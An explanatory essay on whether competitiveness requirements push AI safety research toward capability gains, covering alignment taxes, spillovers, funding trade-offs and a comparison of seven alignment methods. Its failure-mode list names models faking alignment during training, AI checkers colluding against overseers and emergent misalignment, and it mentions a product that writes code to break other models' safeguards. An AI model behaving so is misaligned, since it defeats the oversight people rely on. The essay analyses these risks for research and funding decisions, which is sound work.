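# Whether requiring alignment methods to be competitive steers safety research toward capability gains

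## What a competitiveness requirement is and why it is disputed

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Many alignment researchers accept a competitiveness requirement, under which a safety method should cost little and leave a system about as capable as the unsafe one a rival could build. Supporters argue that developers in a race will not use a method that sets them back, so safety research should aim at methods they would use. Critics argue that the requirement pulls safety research toward work that mainly makes AI more capable, and away from slower designs that might be safer.

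A competitiveness requirement can affect which research gets funded. *The Alignment Project*, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners, offered grants of up to £1 million. Suppose a similar funder can support only one of two teams. The first wants to add synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the data developers already use to train their models. This would take months, and the finished model should be about as capable as it would have been without them. The second wants to develop Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions with stated uncertainty, and pursues no goals. This would take years, and the system could not, on its own, do the jobs customers buy AI agents to do. A competitiveness requirement favors the synthetic documents, and might do so even if the funder thought Scientist AI was more likely to be safe.

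*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests a technique much like the less demanding option. It recommends the technique partly on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that adds little complexity and barely reduces general ability, and that inserting synthetic data requires no new algorithm or architecture.

### Where the requirement comes from

The strict form of the requirement goes back to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who in 2017 asked that an alignment method be secure, competitive and scalable. A secure method works even in the worst circumstances an adversary could create, and researchers can argue in advance that it will. A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. A competitive method yields safe AI that is as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. Developers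 would not need extra engineering for each application or much more data and computation, and they could still use any techniques they liked.

Christiano pointed out that avoiding unsafe AI is easy in itself, since one can always build a spreadsheet instead. The only question is how much one gives up. To make the standard precise, write $R$ for the resources that go into an AI system and $C(R)$ for the part that alignment takes. Christiano would count a strategy as a success if

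$$\frac{C(R)}{R} \to 0$$

as systems grow more powerful. A fixed cost of 5 units meets this condition: it is 5% of a project of 100 units and 0.05% of a project of 10,000. A flat surcharge of 10% does not meet it at any scale, though plenty of people would think 10% a bargain for safe AI.

Christiano remarked that taking the three demands seriously narrows the field of research substantially, and that most research programs seemed very unlikely to satisfy them. Some of them fail because nobody can show that they are secure, not because they are uncompetitive. But a safety strategy that tells developers to avoid some technique fails on competitiveness alone. It is clearly not competitive in general, even though it is very hard to say how large the handicap would be.

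Christiano treated the demands as a target and expected that society would eventually give up some efficiency. Later versions are looser. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the work that people want advanced AI for. On this version, the acceptable burden depends on the lead, so a developer two years ahead could use a method that would be too demanding for a developer two months ahead.

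It is hard to avoid setting some limit on how much competitive disadvantage a safety method can impose. Hubinger gives the example of doing nothing, which is perfectly safe but doesn't change what everyone else does. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers a rule to build only AI of the 2010 level, and dismisses it because the benefits of more advanced AI are strong enough that many actors would build it anyway. It also counts unwillingness to accept the disadvantages of safety measures as a failure mode, meaning a condition under which a safety method has a real chance of not working. There is little dispute about these extremes, but people disagree about how strict the limit should be and how early in a line of research to apply it.

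### The unaligned benchmark

"About as capable" requires a benchmark. In 2018 Christiano proposed using a concrete AI design that would be powerful and probably unsafe as the benchmark, then looking for a safe variant that is nearly as capable.

One of Christiano's benchmarks has three parts, which developers train side by side. A planner searches through long sequences of actions, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. A predictive model estimates what the system would observe after each action, and a scoring model trained on human ratings estimates how much people would like those observations. Together they find the sequence of actions that people would rate most highly. Christiano thought this system could decisively outcompete humans, and gave two reasons to fear it. First, people can rate only what the sensors show, and it is often easier to make sensors show good things than to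 make good things happen. Second, training might produce networks that pursue some other goal while scoring well on every case so far. The research task is to build a system that performs nearly as well without doing anything terrible. The further the safe version falls short, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on aligned AI and accept the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pressure on governments, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow development if they believe other countries are not adopting comparable ones.

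Researchers can also use an existing model as the baseline. *Who Pays More for Safety* (2026) compares a safety-trained model with a version without that training and measures how much less useful the safe model's answers to harmless questions are. A model may answer badly in some language because it never learned the language well, and comparing the two versions helps avoid attributing that weakness to safety training.

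The two benchmarks can give different results. A same-model comparison isolates the competitive disadvantage caused by one method. Christiano's benchmark compares a system with the best one a rival could build, possibly using a very different design. Scientist AI might lose nothing to safety training, because its safety is supposed to come from its design, and still fall far short of a rival's agent.

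### Forms of the alignment tax

The gap between a safe system and its benchmark is called the alignment tax, or sometimes the "safety tax". It is the performance a developer gives up, or the extra money or time it spends, to make the system safe. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk Christiano gave in August 2019, crediting the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. At one extreme, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to skip safety. At the other, according to LessWrong's wiki page *Alignment tax*, a developer must either deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI at all, though reality is probably somewhere in between.

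According to Christiano, one can deal with the tax by getting developers to accept it or by reducing it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* lists two ways to reduce it: advance the algorithms that are already easy to align, or make existing algorithms easier to align. The funder's two applications fit these routes fairly well. Adding documents to today's training data makes an existing algorithm easier to align, and developing Scientist AI advances a design that its proponents think is alignable from the start. So the tax framework does not by itself rule out the slower design, since a funder could back it in the hope that its tax will fall.

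A single figure for the tax obscures the different ways a system can be competitive. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) distinguishes how well a system does its tasks (performance), how much it costs to build and run (cost) and how soon it can exist (date). Which of these matters depends on how the race unfolds. If the first sufficiently powerful AI improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage, a project that finishes 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually, over decades, performance and cost decide the outcome and the date hardly matters.

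*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, makes a similar division. The performance tax is the performance a model loses when it is made safer, which Leike would measure by the extra computation needed to recover it. The development tax is the cost of researchers, human raters and training runs. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost between 5% and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of larger projects, as Christiano had asked. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment work adds before release. This work took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and had since come down to about three. Leike did not expect such savings to continue indefinitely, because more capable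 models will eventually need different techniques.

A method can easily pass on one of these and fail on another. Suppose a week of extra training makes a model safer but worse at writing code, and the model regains its old level only if it answers each request twice and keeps the better answer. The week costs little money and causes little delay. But every answer now takes double the computation, a performance tax of 100%, and Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch. (Leike also prices four attempts on a tenth of all tasks at 40%. Counting only the extra attempts, as the definition requires, gives 30%.)

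The same method might be acceptable for a model that does alignment research inside a laboratory and has no customers. In an example from Leike, such research would cost 1% of the development budget for a new AI system, and a performance tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%. Whether a method counts as competitive therefore depends partly on what it is used for.

Some experiments now make competitiveness a condition for passing. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to counter faults such as deception in small open models. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A method failed, whatever its safety score, if the trained model did clearly worse than the original on any of three tests of general ability. Some ideas from experienced human researchers scored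 zero for this reason. The check penalized only losses of ability, so a method that made the model more capable would pass. These limits suit an experiment on quick repairs to existing models, but as rules for funding a whole field, they would exclude Scientist AI before anyone had measured how safe it was.

### When safety work makes AI more capable

The alignment tax can be negative, meaning that a safety method also makes a system more useful or cheaper. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Leike reports that human raters preferred an InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from September 2024, argues that such methods are better than ones with zero tax, because developers with no interest in safety would adopt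 them to keep up with competitors.

Whether the tax is positive or negative depends on the baseline, though. One reader of the post replied that the model would probably be more useful if raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm. If so, RLHF has a negative tax compared with the raw model, but its safety part has a positive tax compared with a model trained only to be helpful. Another reader observed that safety work can make AI more useful while dangerous AI remains easier to build than safe AI.

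*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an alignment tax as an investment that should help align very powerful AI but lowers a company's earnings over the next 3 to 12 months. An alignment windfall should also help with alignment, but it raises those earnings.

A capability spillover is a gain in general AI ability that results from safety research. It differs from a negative alignment tax because the gain need not occur in the safe system. The replies to the 2024 post give the example of an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before it acts. Checking whether the action is ethical makes the agent slightly slower, so the tax is positive. But another developer can use the same mechanism to check whether the action will work, which makes their agent more capable.

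People who worry about spillovers often appeal to differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposed strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Christiano has used it as a funding criterion in *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for proposals for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. This criterion applies to the research and depends on what else that research makes possible, whereas competitiveness depends on whether anyone would use the finished system.

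Christiano's list of suggested topics shows that the two tests are only loosely related. One topic is how few human ratings an AI system can learn from. Needing fewer ratings would make alignment cheaper and would presumably help any developer who trains on them. Another topic is how to design an aligned AI given a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine more powerful than any real computer, and such a design would not be competitive. Christiano set the strictest standard for finished methods, but he was willing to fund projects that ignored it.

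### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case against the requirement runs together claims that can be true or false independently.

The weakest claim is that safety work has capability spillovers. One well-documented instance is enough to establish this, but not to show how large or common the spillovers are.

A further claim is that the competitiveness requirement increases capability spillovers from safety research. This is a counterfactual claim, which depends on what would have happened without the requirement. Showing that a popular, low-overhead safety method made AI more capable would not settle it, since the same researchers might have done similar work without the requirement, or somebody else might soon have found the same gain. A company might also choose useful safety methods simply because it sells a product, in which case the spillovers could be large even if the requirement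 had nothing to do with them.

Another claim is that the requirement discards safer designs. Evidence for this would be a safer design that researchers or funders dropped because of its cost or performance, not because they doubted its security. The loss matters in practice only if someone could use the design, for instance because regulation holds rivals to the same standard. The claim could be true even if the requirement caused no spillovers. For example, a pass mark like the one Chen and colleagues used could reject the safest method available and accept a filter that doesn't improve any model's capabilities.

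## The arguments for and against the requirement

### The adoption argument

The usual reason for setting a pass mark on cost and performance is an argument about adoption:

1. Several developers are competing to build powerful AI.
2. A developer that uses a costly safety method falls behind rivals that don't.
3. That developer will either drop the method or keep it and lose influence over how AI turns out.
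4. In both cases the method protects hardly anyone, so the research behind it achieved little.

In a 2018 interview, Christiano said that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious person could ignore the race and take as long as necessary to understand AI. But most resources have no owner yet, and whoever has better technology will tend to get more of them, even without a war. Christiano guessed that without competition the problem might still be a third as large, because people also want to be richer next year.

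How quickly a careful developer loses influence depends on how much its safety method slows compounding growth. Suppose two developers start out equal and reinvest their earnings. One grows by 50% a year, while the other's safety method limits it to 45%. The careful developer has about 42% of their combined resources after ten years and 27% after thirty. If the method cuts its growth to 25% a year, its share falls to 14% after ten years. Even a modest handicap eventually matters if it never shrinks, which helps explain why Christiano wanted the overhead of alignment to become a vanishing fraction of the total.

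Developers could also respond to competition by agreeing to use slower methods. Christiano thought that people's behavior, including their ability to reach agreements, probably affects the outcome more than technical research done in advance. But he also thought that increasing this research by 10% would take very little effort, while changing behavior by a similar amount would be an enormous project. On this view, researchers should look for competitive methods because technical research is the part of the problem they can most easily affect.

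### Where the adoption argument can fail

The argument for the requirement fails if an alignment method puts a developer at only a small disadvantage. A developer growing at 45% a year while a rival grows at 50% has little reason to abandon a method that its staff and customers value, and the race may end before the gap becomes large. How much disadvantage developers will accept is an empirical question, but they will presumably accept some, since companies already pay for security and legal review.

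The case for the requirement can also fail if only a few developers matter. Christiano expected the first builders of very powerful AI to have little breathing room, because others would have systems almost as good. But if three companies were years ahead of everyone else and all accepted the same slow method, through an agreement or a regulation, none would fall behind the other two. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) suggest ways to keep the number of such companies small. Governments could license very large computing clusters, and developers could guard their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. They acknowledge that restricting access to computing power might concentrate power in a few hands.

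Some jobs only need a system that is good enough, so it doesn't matter much if a rival's product is better. Leike's in-house alignment researcher is one example, and an AI that checks the plans of a more capable agent might be another. Scientist AI might be good enough for such jobs even if no customer would choose it over an agent, unless its abilities stopped improving at a level too low for useful research. In that case, extra time or money would not help.

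The final step, that research on an unused method achieves little, is the weakest of the four. Such research might make the method more competitive later, or teach people something they can use in a more competitive design. It might also produce a method that is ready if a serious accident makes governments willing to require it. The adoption argument is much more convincing for a finished product than for a five-year research program, because a developer choosing a product has to take it as it is.

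A competitive alignment method also isn't guaranteed to protect anyone. AI researcher Andrew Critch pointed out in 2024 that people can ask an obedient AI to help them build an unsafe one, for instance by using it as a coding assistant. Careless or malicious developers have reasons to skip alignment even when it puts them at no competitive disadvantage.

### The steering argument

Critics mostly accept that developers compete, but they object to how treating competitiveness as a design constraint affects safety research. The steering argument, assembled from several critics, runs as follows. Usefulness is easier to measure than safety, so a test that requires both ends up selecting for usefulness. New designs usually start out slow, so the test eliminates them before anyone can improve them. The low-overhead methods that pass make AI easier to sell, which brings deployment forward and leaves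 less time for the harder problems.

#### Measuring usefulness and safety

Developers quickly learn whether a system has become more useful, because users tell them and benchmark scores rise. According to Guest and colleagues, large-scale risk is harder to observe, since it can depend on rare circumstances and on real-world conditions that developers can't reproduce before release. Researchers have tests for some dangerous tendencies, such as seeking power, but these tests are less informative about catastrophes than a coding benchmark is about coding.

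In *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), David Krueger objects to the term "alignment tax" partly because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. Many of the trade-offs that Krueger expects to persist concern assurance, the work of finding out whether a system is safe. Suppose a training method makes a model more helpful and seems to make it more honest, but checking its honesty would take six months. The tax is negative only if the developer skips the check. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), Krueger adds that when companies call a model aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them, and that assurance may be a much harder problem than alignment.

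A test can also measure the wrong kind of safety. *Product alignment is not superintelligence alignment* (2026) gives the example of a system that follows its user's intentions and will therefore write code to break the safeguards of other models. Customers might be very happy with this system, but its good behavior as a product is little evidence of whether a far more capable successor would be safe.

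One reply is that a competitiveness requirement doesn't reward capability gains because it only sets a minimum, like the pass mark that Chen and colleagues used. But a minimum can still shift the mix of research. For example, if four safety methods seem equally promising and change a model's general ability by −20, −5, 0 and +5 points, a funder who supports them equally puts a quarter of the money into the method that raises ability. If the funder excludes every method that lowers ability by more than one point and splits the same budget between the other two, the method that raises ability gets half. The average change among the funded methods goes from −5 to +2.5 points, even though nobody intended to reward capability gains.

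The shift matters less if somebody else would have found the same gain anyway. Guest and colleagues doubt that incidental capability insights are a major effect of alignment research, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. This is a good reason to expect small spillovers from any one project, but it also weakens the case for funding it publicly. If companies would soon have developed a useful method themselves, a grant for it would do little to accelerate capabilities or improve safety.

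Guest and colleagues conclude that governments and charities should favor work with a high ratio of risk reduction to usefulness. They don't rule out useful methods, since a funder with a large budget will run out of projects with very high ratios and move on to lower ones. The rule is a sensible correction to what companies already pay for. But on its own, it would give the top score to a method that greatly reduces risk and adds nothing to usefulness, even if nobody ever used it. The adoption argument accounts for the chance that somebody will use the method, which the rule leaves out.

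#### Slow designs

The claim that funders discard designs before they can improve has less direct support. The closest example comes from Jan Kulveit of the research group ACS, in a comment on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research. Kulveit recalls a retreat in early 2023 where the group discussed why language models were weak agents and how to fix that. Letting models write out their thoughts seemed an obvious improvement. The group decided not to publish these ideas because they would advance capabilities, and it kept working on a theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit says that ACS then had trouble keeping people and raising money, and that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take.

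Kulveit's experience suggests that visible results attract funding, as we would expect if the steering argument were right. But Kulveit doesn't say that a funder rejected the theory for being uncompetitive. Funders may have doubted that it would work, or not understood it.

In principle, a funder can avoid the problem by applying the requirement late, as Christiano was willing to do with designs that need a hypercomputer. This works for designs that become more efficient with further research, but some safety measures are likely to become a greater competitive disadvantage as AI improves. Krueger gives the example of keeping people involved in decisions. An organization may need weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI that acts on its own output might need milliseconds. The faster the AI becomes, the more its owner gives up by waiting for people. Delaying the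 requirement might therefore not make human oversight any more competitive, and the requirement would count most against oversight just when AI was becoming most powerful.

#### Earlier deployment

Critch holds that advances in alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies immediately use the ability to make a system do what people want in their products and in the tools they build for their own programmers. Guest and colleagues describe two ways this can speed up later systems: useful products earn money that the company can spend on the next model, and useful models help with AI research.

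Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that even successful safety work could be harmful if it leads to earlier deployment. Legible problems are those that company leaders and policymakers can understand, while illegible problems are those they are likely to overlook. Wei Dai assumes that these decision-makers probably won't release an AI while a legible problem remains unsolved, so solving one brings the release date forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Wei Dai concludes that work on very legible problems may have negative value, and that explaining an obscure problem to decision-makers is almost as good as solving it. Methods that pass a competitiveness test will often address legible problems, because a company is unlikely to accept even a small competitive disadvantage to fix a problem it doesn't see.

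In Wei Dai's reconstruction, Christiano replies that researchers may have to solve a legible problem before they can solve a less legible one. Aligning current models might teach researchers skills they need to align much more capable ones. Wei Dai accepts this possibility but asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

A commenter questioned the assumption that leaders would wait for an AI's faults to be fixed before deploying it. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders deploy AI despite obvious faults, fixing those faults makes the deployed system safer without bringing deployment forward by much.

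This disagreement also determines how much weight to give what Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley and Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". A developer won't release a system so badly aligned that it is useless or likely to ruin the company. A partially aligned system may be profitable to release but still too dangerous for everyone else. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner $1 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and the owner's own life is a tiny part of that total.

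Whether partial alignment helps or harms society can depend on whether the developer would have released the system without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer gains 10 units from releasing a system and loses 50 in a catastrophe, while society as a whole gains 20 and loses 1,000. The developer will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, but society benefits only if it is below 2%. If a safety method lowers the chance from 40% to 10%, the developer releases a system it would otherwise have withheld, and society's expected result falls from 0 to −80. If the chance was 15% to begin with, the developer would have released the system anyway, so lowering the chance to 10% improves society's expected result from −130 to −80.

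Partial success can also hide a problem. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't do more to align its Bing chatbot, which behaved strangely in public in 2023. The episode made more people aware of alignment problems and did little harm, whereas a well-behaved chatbot might have reassured them about methods that may not work on more capable systems. This is a reasonable argument for leaving harmless failures visible, but it is much less attractive when failures can be serious.

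### Nielsen's case against alignment as a goal

Michael Nielsen, a scientist known for work on quantum computing, made a broader criticism in a 2025 talk. He thinks that people worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every task, focus too much on whether it will escape human control. In his view, the more basic danger is the power it would give to whoever directs it.

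The argument relies on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. In Nielsen's version, there may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. One candidate is a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Another is mirror bacteria, artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. A superintelligence could find such recipes much sooner than people would and make them usable by people with little expertise.

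Nielsen doesn't expect alignment to prevent this, because some governments and idealists will want AI that seeks the truth without restrictions, and others will remove the restrictions from existing models. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of additional training could make an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. He also argues that alignment research makes superintelligence easier to develop commercially. He describes alignment research as safety that the market supplies, while measures nobody can sell, such as stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, remain neglected.

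Nielsen doesn't single out the competitiveness requirement, but his criticism applies most strongly to the methods that satisfy it, because the market will supply a cheap method that customers like. But his criticism offers little support for slower designs such as Scientist AI, which even without goals of its own could explain how to make a pathogen unless someone restricted its answers. A funder who accepted Nielsen's argument would move money away from both applications and toward institutions that can control dangerous technologies.

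Readers of the talk raised several objections. One suggested that developers might align AI to the principle of not creating technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. A superintelligence could presumably foresee many dangers, just as physicists conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission. This would help with systems that follow the principle, but Nielsen is worried about systems whose owners don't want it. A more damaging objection is that AI could kill people without any recipe for ruin. If AI systems ran enough robots and infrastructure, they could together cut people off from basic necessities. Alignment might prevent this, but controls on laboratories that make viruses would not.

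Another reader argued that defenses against particular technologies only delay the danger, and that an aligned superintelligence could provide lasting protection. Others answered that existing governments would resist giving any system so much authority, or would align it with their own interests. Nielsen has a good case that alignment alone is not enough, but a weaker one that more alignment research does net harm. That claim is true only if the harm from acceleration outweighs the benefit of a lower risk of losing control, and he doesn't estimate either.

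### Soares's serial-time model

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded to researchers who say that their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more. He thinks that most such work does more harm than good, and he used a toy model to explain how accelerating capabilities could outweigh the progress on alignment.

Suppose that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. If only a tenth of the researchers did the right work, and only half the time, 1,800 people could finish the same work in ten years. The other 100 person-years consist of four 25-year parts. Different people can work on these parts at the same time, but adding people to a part can't shorten it.

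If AGI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. Now suppose that some line of research completes all 900 parallel person-years but makes AGI arrive two years sooner. The field has 24 years, the four long parts remain unfinished, and the extra 900 person-years don't save anyone. In general, if AGI would have arrived in $T$ years and the research brings it forward by $a$ years, alignment succeeds only when

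$$T - a \geq 25.$$

Because of this threshold, acceleration does great harm in some cases and none in others. Losing six months changes nothing if $T = 26$, and losing two years changes nothing if $T = 40$. If $T = 20$, the field fails even without the acceleration. When the date is uncertain, the harm from a two-year acceleration depends on how likely it is that AGI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now. If every date from 5 to 45 years away is equally likely, the acceleration lowers the chance of success by 2/40, or 5 percentage points. That is a serious loss, but a method that offered a larger gain elsewhere could make up for it.

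One objection is that Soares assumes the split between serial and parallel work, including the four 25-year parts, rather than deriving it from data. He defends something like it by pointing to the history of mathematics and physics, where a field sometimes builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation finds better ones. He thinks alignment may need several such rounds. But if the longest part took 5 years and AGI were 26 years away, the field could lose two years without danger. His conclusion depends on serial work being the bottleneck, and people who expect mostly experiments and engineering have no reason to accept that it is.

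Another objection is that a single researcher speeds up AGI very little. One commenter argued that AGI would be delayed by a small but real amount if OpenAI withdrew from the race, and by about zero if a bright doctoral student did. The student would also give up a lot of useful experience. Losing two years takes the combined effect of many researchers, so the model applies more to norms for a field than to one person's project.

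Soares is more favorable to theoretical work on the nature of agents, even where it might advance capabilities. He regards that work as mostly serial and thinks its researchers are more likely to withhold a dangerous result. He also observes that unusual research is less likely to speed up AGI but might speed it up by more, whereas somebody else would probably soon repeat a mainstream result.

AI that does research could change the model by making serial work faster. Suppose useful AI researchers appear when AGI is still $w$ years away at the ordinary pace. They make serial alignment work $s$ times faster, but they also make capability research $c$ times faster. The last $w$ years of capability progress then take only $w/c$ calendar years, and alignment researchers get $s \times w/c$ years' worth of serial work done in that time. Alignment succeeds if

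$$(T - w) + \frac{s}{c}\,w \geq 25.$$

If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, $s/c$ is 1 and $T$ must still be at least 25. Faster research helps only if it favors alignment. If acceleration has left 24 years and AI researchers arrive with two years left, they would have to speed up serial alignment work 1.5 times as much as capability work. If AGI is only five years away and they arrive with three years left, the ratio has to be nearly 8.

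There is some reason to doubt that the ratio will be high. Ngo argues that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capability research. He thinks that if laboratories had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment succeeded on work with short training runs and measurable faults, which is closer to Soares's parallel work. But AIs that do research may not need a human generation to abandon a bad concept. A laboratory could start a fresh copy with different assumptions in an afternoon, although the copy would still have learned from papers that use the old concepts.

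The model is also awkward for people who use it to oppose small accelerations. If AGI is five years away and the serial work takes 25, avoiding two months of acceleration won't leave enough time for it. The field would need either a long delay or AI that strongly favors alignment.

### Weighing a cheap method against a slow one

A simple calculation can bring adoption, safety and acceleration together. The numbers below are illustrative, and risk means the chance of an AI catastrophe in percentage points:

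$$\text{net value} = (\text{chance of use} \times \text{risk reduction if used}) - (\text{months of acceleration} \times \text{risk per month}).$$

Method A is cheap, like the synthetic documents in the funder's first application. It has a 90% chance of use and would lower risk by 2 points, but it brings powerful AI forward by half a month, and each month adds 1 point of risk. Its net value is

$$0.9 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1.3 \text{ points}.$$

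Method B is slow and expensive, like Scientist AI. It causes no acceleration and would lower risk by 20 points if developers used it. If the chance that they use it is $p$, it lowers risk by $20p$ points in expectation, so it beats A whenever $p$ is above 1.3/20, or 6.5%.

Suppose the funder rejects any method that makes a system more than 10% more expensive to run, and B would triple the cost. The funder then rejects B whether its chance of use is 5%, which makes it worth 1 point, or 50%, which makes it worth 10. On these numbers, rejecting B is correct in the first case. A funder who instead weighs cost through its effect on the chance of use can reject B in the first case and support it in the second.

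Acceleration has a fairly small effect on this result. If A caused none, it would be worth 1.8 points, and B would need a 9% chance of use instead of 6.5%. Most of the case for B comes from the assumption that it is ten times as protective as A. If B lowered risk by only 5 points, it would need a 26% chance of use. The critics' complaint about lost designs can therefore be valid even if capability spillovers are negligible, but it depends heavily on slower designs being much safer. If the two methods would fail under the same conditions, B's advantage could be much smaller than it looks.

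The calculation also depends on what companies would do anyway. If there is an 80% chance that they would soon develop A themselves, funding it is worth about a fifth as much, or 0.26 points, and B needs only a 1.3% chance of use. Guest and colleagues advise funding what companies neglect for this reason.

Judging each project in isolation can mislead a funder. If twenty teams each develop a method like A, their accelerations might add up to ten months while their protections largely overlap, so that together they lower risk by 6 points. The total would then be 0.9 × 6 − 10, or −4.6 points, even though every team calculated that its own project was worth 1.3. Ngo recommends that researchers assume they are choosing for many people besides themselves, partly because others will copy them or reason in the same way. The total would be higher if the accelerations also overlapped because several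 teams had found the same improvement.

Researchers disagree even about whether faster AI progress makes people less safe. Critch points out that it can sometimes make them safer, because AGI that arrives later might have a large stock of unused computing power available and improve very suddenly. He was also pleased that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, since this helped the public understand what was coming. Krueger thinks that the jump from removing people from decisions would be far larger than any jump from unused hardware. Ngo observes that people have used the same kind of argument to defend faster algorithms, more investment and better use of existing models. If they speed up every input now, hardly anything will be left to slow progress later.

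Ngo's history gives a reason to be wary of weighted judgment in general. Researchers who want to work on an exciting project can usually find a scenario in which it does more good than harm, and he compares their arguments to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts. A strict cutoff is harder to manipulate, because a funder can measure how much slower a model runs but has to guess how likely anyone is to use it in ten years. Advocates of slow designs can also exploit weighted judgment, by insisting that a project has, say, a 7% chance of being used and should therefore continue.

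A funder can limit this problem without going back to a cutoff. Guest and colleagues suggest asking applicants to explain in detail why their project reduces risk in particular, and having outside experts criticize the explanation. Ngo wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on and to admit when those beliefs prove wrong. For method B, the funder could record at the start why it thinks the chance of use is above 6.5%, for example because it expects a regulation or a fall in running costs, and reconsider the grant if neither happens.

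## How cheap and costly safety designs compare on paper

The case for funding a slow design depends mostly on how much safer it would be than the cheap alternatives. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, compares seven alignment methods by their exposure to seven failure modes. One of these failure modes is an unaffordable alignment tax, so the comparison covers cost as well as safety.

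### Seven methods and what they cost

Three of the methods are variations on how developers already train language models. One is RLHF, and another is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which replaces some or all of the human raters with a model that rates answers against a written set of principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels examples for a model that is better at the task, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. In experiments, this has worked on some tasks but not all. Developers can fit any of these methods into their usual training, so the tax is low.

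Representation engineering works on a model's internal activity. For instance, researchers show the model examples of honest and dishonest behavior, find the pattern of activity that distinguishes them, and strengthen or weaken that pattern. This needs little retraining, and Dung and Mai see no evidence that it makes models much less capable.

In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The debaters should expose errors that the judge would have missed. But if each makes three arguments, a single question takes six arguments and a verdict. Dung and Mai are unsure whether developers would accept this much work. An AI could reduce it by standing in for the human judge most of the time, or a small amount of debate training might be enough.

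Iterated amplification takes more human labor because, as Dung and Mai understand it, a person has to split every hard task into easier ones. If this takes ten minutes per task and training requires a million tasks, the splitting alone takes about 83 person-years. The method's performance is probably also limited, since some tasks will be too complicated for any person to split. Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained this way. An AI could learn to do the splitting, but the new model would then learn less from human supervision, which is the main reason to expect the model to be safe.

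Scientist AI replaces the standard training method, in which a model first learns to imitate text and then learns from example answers and feedback. Dung and Mai expected Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

### Where each method might fail

Besides an unaffordable tax, the comparison covers six failure modes:

- Capability jump: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
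- Early deception: a model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. In one experiment, models that learned to write insecure code also began to misbehave in many unrelated areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
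- Bad generalization: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the method is prone to the failure mode.

| Method | Tax too high | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
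| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

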